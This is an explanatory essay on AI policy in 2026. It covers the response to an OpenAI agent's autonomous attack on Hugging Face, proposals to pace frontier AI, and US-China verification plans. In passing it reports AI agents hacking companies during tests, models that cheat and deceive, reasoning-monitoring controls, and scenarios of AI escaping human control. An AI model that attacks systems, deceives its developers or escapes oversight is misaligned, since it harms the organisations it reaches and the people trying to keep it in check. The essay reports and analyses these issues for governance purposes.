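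Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI identified the source on 20 July and disclosed it the next day. The public learned the cause within a week, partly because OpenAI chose to explain it. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that laws in California, New York and Illinois may not have required a report. Three of the four kinds of incident those laws cover involve actual injury, death or very large damage. The fourth involves a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which would have been hard to establish.

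A pandemic would be much harder to trace. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay that tests several possible disasters against a list of conditions, notes that scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. Even if they agreed on the origin of a future outbreak, they might never learn whether AI had helped cause it. AI would probably also help develop treatments, which would give people a reason to want more AI.

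### Whether rivals draw the same lesson

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Because nothing terrible has happened yet, people can disagree about whether an incident is a warning or a minor bug. The responses to the Hugging Face attack support this argument. Amodei took the attack as a reason to slow down and feared that similar agents might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports.

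Others drew a commercial lesson from the attack. Limits on the leading American models' cybersecurity abilities had prevented Hugging Face from using them to defend itself, so it had turned to Chinese models. Nvidia then launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to promote open security tools. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes the alliance as mostly a lobbying effort against limits on open models. An article in Lawfare argues that OpenAI's account of the attack also advertised how powerful its models were, though the article doesn't suggest that the company staged anything.

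Tan predicts that a warning disaster won't slow a winner-takes-all race, because the prize stays just as large. In his model, a warning could still delay deployment if it made competitors less confident in their own AI, but not if it only made them distrust a rival's. Amodei warned against treating the attack as one company's failure. Anthropic had reason to take this seriously. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own models had hacked three companies during tests.

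A shock can also make governments race harder. The Soviet satellite Sputnik, often cited as a warning that worked, convinced Americans that they were behind and needed to catch up. *Warning shots*, another Effective Altruism Forum essay, notes that the budget of America's National Science Foundation had tripled by 1959. A disaster with Chinese AI could have the same effect if it persuaded Washington that China was ahead.

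### What followed within three months

OpenAI changed its practices fastest. Besides pausing in August, it kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also began to require monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever the model was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol and was using tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff had to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

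The commercial race continued. A week after OpenAI admitted responsibility, Sam Altman was in Washington to push for a quick rollout of its latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). GPT-6 Astra went on sale on 3 September, about six weeks after the admission. Later that month several companies signed the voluntary White House Accord.

Members of Congress responded with bills and an inquiry. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down. The FRONTIER Act, introduced the same day, would require audits and let the commerce secretary restrict development that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms* reports that Senator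 Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack.

None of this became federal law within three months. By 17 September neither bill had reached the House floor, and representatives were about to leave Washington until after the November elections. Jay Obernolte, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, called the process "frustratingly slow" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

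The Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November, and its wording might not cover another attack like the one on Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems that companies offer to others. That attack began in a test and mostly involved a model OpenAI had not released.

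Three months is a short time for a legislature, and the attack hurt nobody. A deadly disaster might produce laws much faster. For example, the United States enacted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But deaths don't guarantee a good response. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* estimates that COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, and finds that governments have since done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic.

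Disruption to daily life may matter more than an attack's sophistication. The same essay compares a 2015 cyberattack that cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours with the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. The Ukrainian attack was more sophisticated but made little lasting impression outside the security community. The Colonial attack never touched the pipeline's controls but led to queues for petrol, panic buying and White House involvement. The attack on Hugging Face was, by this standard, easy for most people to ignore.

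### The doomed climber

If AI is bound to fail, an early failure seems better than a late one. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne develop this idea into an argument against making AI safer. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so if she gets it, she may die instead of breaking a few bones.

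Applied to AI, their argument has four premises:

- AI will certainly fail at some point. (They define a failure as an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.)
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
- Safety measures mean that AI will probably be more powerful when it first fails.
- We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

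If all four premises are true, we shouldn't make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues offer this as a puzzle and ask anyone who dislikes the conclusion to say which premise is false. They don't object to ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because the instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

The easiest premise to doubt is that failure is certain. Suppose an early failure would do 1 unit of harm and a later one 10. Safety measures then reduce the expected harm if they leave less than a 10 percent chance of the later failure. If the later failure would be 1,000 times as bad as the early one, the chance has to be below 0.1 percent. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety measures could ever be that reliable. They argue that safety depends on fallible people, that each improvement is harder than the last, and that safety will sometimes fall behind danger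 even if it usually keeps up. These are good reasons to expect failures, but they don't make a failure certain.

The third premise is partly right, because companies may use safer methods to go faster. But in Gan's model, this cancelled only about a quarter of the benefit of better safety research. Some safety measures, such as delaying a more powerful model, also limit capabilities instead of making it safer to increase them.

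The second premise is flawed in a less obvious way, because it leaves out what happens after the first failure. A low fall is a large improvement only if it makes the climber stop, and she may try again. Suppose a low fall does 1 unit of harm and a high one 100, and there is a 90 percent chance that she climbs again after a low fall and then falls from high up. Refusing her the chalk leads to an expected harm of 1 + 0.9 × 100, or 91. If she had better equipment and an 80 percent chance of a high fall, the expected harm would be only 80.

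Cappelen and colleagues consider a similar objection. A terrorist plans to blow up a village, a town and a city, and we can save only the village. Saving it means the first successful attack will be worse, but it is still the right thing to do. They reply that the choice is less clear if losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. That may be true, but their reply depends on people learning from a small disaster and on safety measures then working, and elsewhere in the paper they doubt both.

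In a footnote they discuss someone who thinks a mild failure would change nothing, while a worse one would end all climbing for good. They call this view "somewhat naive" but admit they have no decisive argument against it. It is close to the hope of Russell's unnamed executive. That hope requires a disaster bad enough to make everyone stop but mild enough to survive, and nobody can arrange for the first disaster to be that size.

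Some smokers quit after a mild heart attack, but no doctor would tell a smoker to wait for one. Similarly, a small AI disaster may be better than a large one, but waiting for a disaster doesn't ensure that it will be small or that people will stop the race afterwards.

They can decide some of that beforehand. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, doubts that a shock would suddenly bring the world to its senses, and urges people to prepare now so that they can use any warning that comes. Preparation helped with the FRONTIER Act. Its authors had published a draft in June, so they could introduce the bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure, although they still couldn't make Congress vote on it.

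## Agreements and rules that would slow all developers

People can try to slow AI developers through agreements or laws instead of waiting for a disaster. To protect people even if developers succeed, such a plan needs evidence that a system is safe when it works as well as its makers hope, time to produce that evidence, and assurance that rivals are doing the same. Drug companies have all three. A trial shows what a drug does to patients when it works, it can take years, and no rival may sell an untested version in the meantime.

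Most of the proposals that companies, politicians and researchers made in 2026 would provide time and assurance. They would not provide evidence that a superintelligence is safe, because nobody yet knows how to produce it. The usefulness of a slowdown therefore depends on the research people do during it.

### Amodei's three steps

In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training AI more powerful than GPT-4. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that the idea had "made little sense" then, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 had little ability to act coherently on their own or deceive people, so they were too simple to teach researchers much about misalignment. Today's models cheat, deceive and break into computers, so researchers can examine why.

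This is a good argument about alignment experiments, but other preparations don't need a capable model. In 2023, governments could have started writing laws, training inspectors and developing ways to track chips, all of which take years.

Amodei proposed three steps, which developers and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models.
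2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check that both sides comply.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* reports that the evaluators would get desks, badges, company laptops and nearly the same permissions as Anthropic's own risk teams. Amodei cites the precedent of banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. The other two steps depend on this one because a company has little reason to trust a rival's promise to slow down if nobody can see whether the rival keeps it, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of hidden progress.

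Amodei wanted companies to start setting standards voluntarily because laws take time to pass, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. President Trump and the Chinese government objected to his essay within days, so his third step started badly.

### How his rivals replied

Within nine hours, the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Sam Altman agreed that developers needed to "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access, according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026).

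Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and reshared an interview in which he had suggested that competitors review each other's models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed to the "right path forward" and linked it to his own proposal for an industry-wide body that would test frontier models (Sharma, 2026, *From AI race to AI brakes*).

Inc. Russia reports that by the summer, 1,178 people at leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow frontier AI if necessary.

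None of the three replies included a limit on speed. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). This broke no promise, because Hassabis hadn't made one about speed. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* doubts that commercial rivals can restrain themselves as scientists have. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists agreed on precautions for the new field of DNA research. Boeing, by contrast, hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus, and people died. Gan's model also predicts that voluntary pledges to slow down won't be kept.

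### What Anthropic did by itself

In June Anthropic had offered to slow down only if every rival did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. On 30 November Amodei announced measures without that condition in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Freedom Bunker list the main ones:

- Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wants to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft and to improve its alignment. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.
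- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. Amodei calls this an experiment.
- Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.
- It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others.

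Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. OpenAI's pauses followed attacks and bad test results, so Anthropic's delay is better evidence that a developer will slow down because of what might happen. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus in October. That makes the delay more credible, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but it also means the November announcement was only partly new. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 earlier that month, so the delay will mostly affect future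 sales.

### The law Amodei wants

Amodei still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop building it if the company no longer believed it could be built safely.

He does want a common rule. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) quotes him as saying that only a law can ensure widespread compliance. His proposal would require companies at or near the frontier to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and evaluators would work inside every company. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, or one that reached a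 capability threshold without matching safeguards.

The newest part is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could extend the wait. This would give people time to study each model before it helped build the next one. Amodei compares the limit to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

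A waiting period also doesn't require an exact definition of recursive self-improvement. Amodei wants to prevent a model from building its successor without human involvement or understanding, which he thinks may become possible soon. He doesn't want to ban using AI to write code that filters training data, which companies have done for years.

Federal law would set a minimum, and states could mostly go further. Companies that obeyed it would still be liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points and adds that liability alone isn't enough. But he objects that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence while trying to set a good example, and he considers the example woefully inadequate.

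### How much time these measures would gain

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, has estimated how long each measure would delay dangerous AI. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) presents the results. In the group's model, the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks, because Anthropic's other research continues and can make up most of the lost time. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher, and Amodei also expects the research to make up only part of the delay.

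Waiting periods do more because they apply to one model after another:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they come from a group that wants a much longer slowdown. Lifland also generously assumes strict rules, under which the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. Amodei would apply it only to significantly more capable models.

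The larger disagreement is about how much time people need. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, even with AI helping with the research. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. American rules could gain developers most of the time they need if Amodei is right about alignment, but a few months would be only a small part of that time if Lifland is right.

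Lifland and Amodei also disagree about what to limit. Lifland would cap the computing power companies use for AI research, while Amodei prefers to block models that lack adequate safeguards. Regulators can measure computing power more easily than they can judge whether a model is safe. But a cap would also slow a company that had solved its safety problems, unless the cap exempted safety research.

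### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

Hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI proposed limits of its own in *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They therefore want to limit how much smarter than people AI may become. The limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The test for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

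OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Outsiders can't verify the scores because OpenAI tests its models on private code, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A limit based on perplexity could also miss abilities that come from training models to reason.

Diario TI identifies larger gaps, since OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Amodei would leave these decisions to the law, while OpenAI relies on agreement between companies. OpenAI writes that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, and an agreement without inspectors would do little to change that.

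### Whether pacing protects the leading companies

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, called Amodei's plan "Skynet with a press office". Skynet is the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. According to Freedom Bunker, he objected that large companies would write the rules and shut out newcomers, because they can afford many lawyers. He also objected that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI, but not about aligning the officials who would have the power to switch it off.

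Suppose, to use invented numbers, that audits cost every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.06 percent of sales for a company that sells $33 billion of AI a year, and 20 percent for one that sells $100 million. Amodei's proposal avoids the worst of this disparity because it would exempt most small companies. But a small company that wanted to reach the frontier would eventually have to pay for the audits.

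The speed limit has the opposite effect. If the leader has to wait 90 days before its best model can help build the next one, its rivals have 90 days to catch up. A company that only wanted to protect its position would be more likely to ask for expensive audits than for a waiting period. Altman said in July that the difficulty was to slow down without letting the largest developers use regulation to keep competitors out, and without the appearance of collusion.

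Le Pogam's worry about officials is harder to answer. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland replies that disputed decisions are unavoidable because the science of measuring AI risk is immature. He would still rather trust the government than let companies judge their own risks.

The appearance of collusion is also a legal problem. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to train their models more slowly, a court might compare them to two oil companies that agreed to pump less oil. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because competition on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The court ruled that the association couldn't defend the ban by arguing that competition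 itself was harmful. AI companies that defended a slowdown on safety grounds would be making a similar argument.

It is legally safer for each company to slow down alone, or for companies to lobby together for a law. Agreements on technical standards are also usually easier to defend than agreements on how much to produce. If Congress limits the pace of development, companies that obey the limit aren't colluding, which is another reason to prefer a law to a private agreement.

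### What the current agreements and bills would limit

Four public initiatives from the autumn of 2026 differ greatly in what they would limit:

| Initiative | Status in December 2026 | Who would have to comply | Limit on speed or capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary, in effect | Six US companies | None |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Voluntary declaration | Six countries and ten companies | None |
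| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill in Congress | Developers under US law | Ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development |
| UN Secretary-General's call | Request for a global framework within a year | Potentially every country | Not yet specified |

Under the White House Accord, each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and has an internal team check that the monitoring works. It also hires an outside auditor and puts a committee of independent directors in charge of oversight. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reports that the signers said it might make sense to turn these steps into law later.

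The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements for now (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies don't share an auditor or a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so a pass at one company may not mean the same as a pass at another. Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to have their internal teams and auditors in place by the end of the year and to set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. If Congress later passed a speed limit, auditors could check compliance with it, provided they had gained enough access.

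France, Canada and four other countries signed the Paris Call on 9 November, along with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signers set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Sharing warnings could still help, since OpenAI had missed early signs of the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face attack.

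Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the bill would criminalise today's AI. Casar has since called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement in the next Congress. That would be closer to Amodei's speed limit, which would only slow self-improvement through a waiting period.

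Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He can bring governments together but can't make them agree to a framework or comply with it.

The companies and the White House have so far agreed only to measures that let each developer set its own pace. The bill that would take away that choice hasn't passed, and it wouldn't bind China if it did.

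### An agreement between the United States and China

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published its answer to this problem, *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario of what the group thinks governments should do, not a forecast. According to the group's announcement, a deal between the United States and China in the scenario delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's six writers, told Axios for *First look* that the delay would give society more time to prepare for superintelligence and solve the problems it brings.

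Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, explains how the deal would work. The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find almost all the existing ones, and then move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side could inspect the other's. They would set a common ceiling on how capable AI may be and raise it together.

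In the mid-2030s they stop development at AI about as capable as the most brilliant people. They keep this AI in closely guarded data centres, where people and other AI systems monitor it, and use it to work on alignment. They allow superintelligence only once they are confident they have AI they can trust.

China might agree because it shares some of these fears and is currently behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. A tie would also answer the Chinese objection to Amodei's proposal, which would keep limits on the chips China can buy. Lifland would go further and pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. If China still insisted on racing, the United States would have lost some of its lead, and it would resume research as slowly as it could without losing the race.

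The deal also can't last forever. Astral Codex Ten points out that arms control treaties often collapse, and that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran held for barely two years. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so someone might eventually be able to train dangerous AI on equipment small enough to hide. The two countries therefore need to use the time well, the issue Amodei raised in 2023.

A stricter proposal, which Lifland calls Plan S, would stop the dangerous research instead of raising a ceiling. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research until development can proceed safely. People could keep using today's safe AI.

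### Computing power that builds up during a slowdown

Under Plan A, the two countries hold back software improvements but keep building data centres. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that this would make a breakdown of the deal far more dangerous. It compares the plan to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry wood.

The danger is an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself so quickly that people can't keep up. By the AI Futures Project's estimate, ten times as much computing power makes the explosion about five times as fast. Forethought expects computing power to grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold ones, so it makes the explosion 5 × 5, or 25, times as fast:

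| When the deal breaks down | Computing power compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Duration, if it would have taken a year in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | about 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | about 600 times | less than a day |

A country that cheated could therefore win before its rival reacted. Each country would also fear that the other was about to cheat, and so have a reason to cheat first.

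The AI Futures Project knew about this problem. It proposes that each country put its data centres where the other can destroy them. Almost all the American ones would be in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada. The chips would also stop working without regular coded messages from the rival government. If one country broke the deal, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy the offender's data centres.

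Forethought doubts that a government would carry out this threat. If China caught the United States cheating and destroyed the American data centres, it would expect to lose its own in return, along with factories and much of its economy. In Plan A, the same fear of retaliation that stops nuclear powers from attacking each other would protect the country that cheated.

Forethought suggests limiting chips and data centres instead, and letting software improve slowly. That would leave less unused computing power for a cheat to exploit. But software ideas leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, and large models that write out their reasoning may be a safer source of capability than smaller ones that reason in a form people can't read. Forethought isn't sure which approach is better but would start by limiting hardware, because governments can add data centres later more easily than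 they can persuade anyone to destroy them.

How much this objection matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. If AI were almost certain to kill everyone, a faster explosion could hardly make things worse. If the risk were only about 10 percent because a shortage of computing power would have prevented an explosion, Plan A could create a new danger. Forethought is still sympathetic to the plan and agrees that people will need to slow AI at some point.

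### What inspectors could and couldn't check

Most plans for inspection start with computing power. Frontier AI requires it, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes, and hardware is easier to count than ideas. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories make them. Inspectors could track each chip from the factory to a data centre, much as nuclear inspectors track uranium.

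To check a chip's location, a trusted computer could send it a signal, which the chip would answer using a secret digital key. Signals can't travel faster than light, so an answer within 10 milliseconds would prove that the chip was within 1,500 kilometres of that computer. This check fails if somebody extracts the key and uses it elsewhere. Tracking chips is still more promising than searching for secret data centres, because a developer can split one training run across many buildings.

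Without seeing a developer's code, inspectors could also estimate the largest training run that a group of chips could have completed. They would multiply the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran. For example, 10,000 chips that each did 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> calculations a second for 90 days would do about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. A treaty could set its limit as a number of calculations. Inspectors would still need monitoring equipment to tell whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions. According to Astral Codex Ten, this equipment will probably take a year or two to develop.

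The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. A training run that would take three months on all of a country's chips would take almost 17 years on the missing 1.5 percent. The group expects a secret project to need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion. But if researchers found a method 100 times as efficient, the 17-year training run would take only two months. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group says that its members had different intuitions about secret projects and that it is still substantially uncertain.

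Critics of the plan think it does too little about such discoveries. In the discussion of the group's announcement, one reader wanted to restrict what AI researchers may tell each other, whereas Plan A would make their ideas public. A participant replied that if only the two governments knew of a very efficient method, each could use it without the other finding out. Kokotajlo told Axios that AI companies should be open about everything except the weights of their models, so that outsiders could check their work. Openness makes secret breakthroughs less likely but also gives the latest methods to anyone with hidden chips.

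In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) finds workable ways to check compliance with some international AI agreements but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. A government might let inspectors count the chips in a commercial data centre but would be much less willing to let a rival examine its drones.

Counting chips also can't settle questions of judgement. An evaluator at Anthropic could see that researchers had used a new model within the 14-day wait, but would have to decide whether their work was exempt. That could be difficult, because a better way to find flaws in a model might make it safer and also help to train a stronger one.

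The common ceiling in Plan A has the same difficulty. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how to make computing power visible but contains no procedures for making decisions. Even if inspectors confirmed that both countries had obeyed the ceiling for years, the two governments could still disagree about whether it was safe to raise it.
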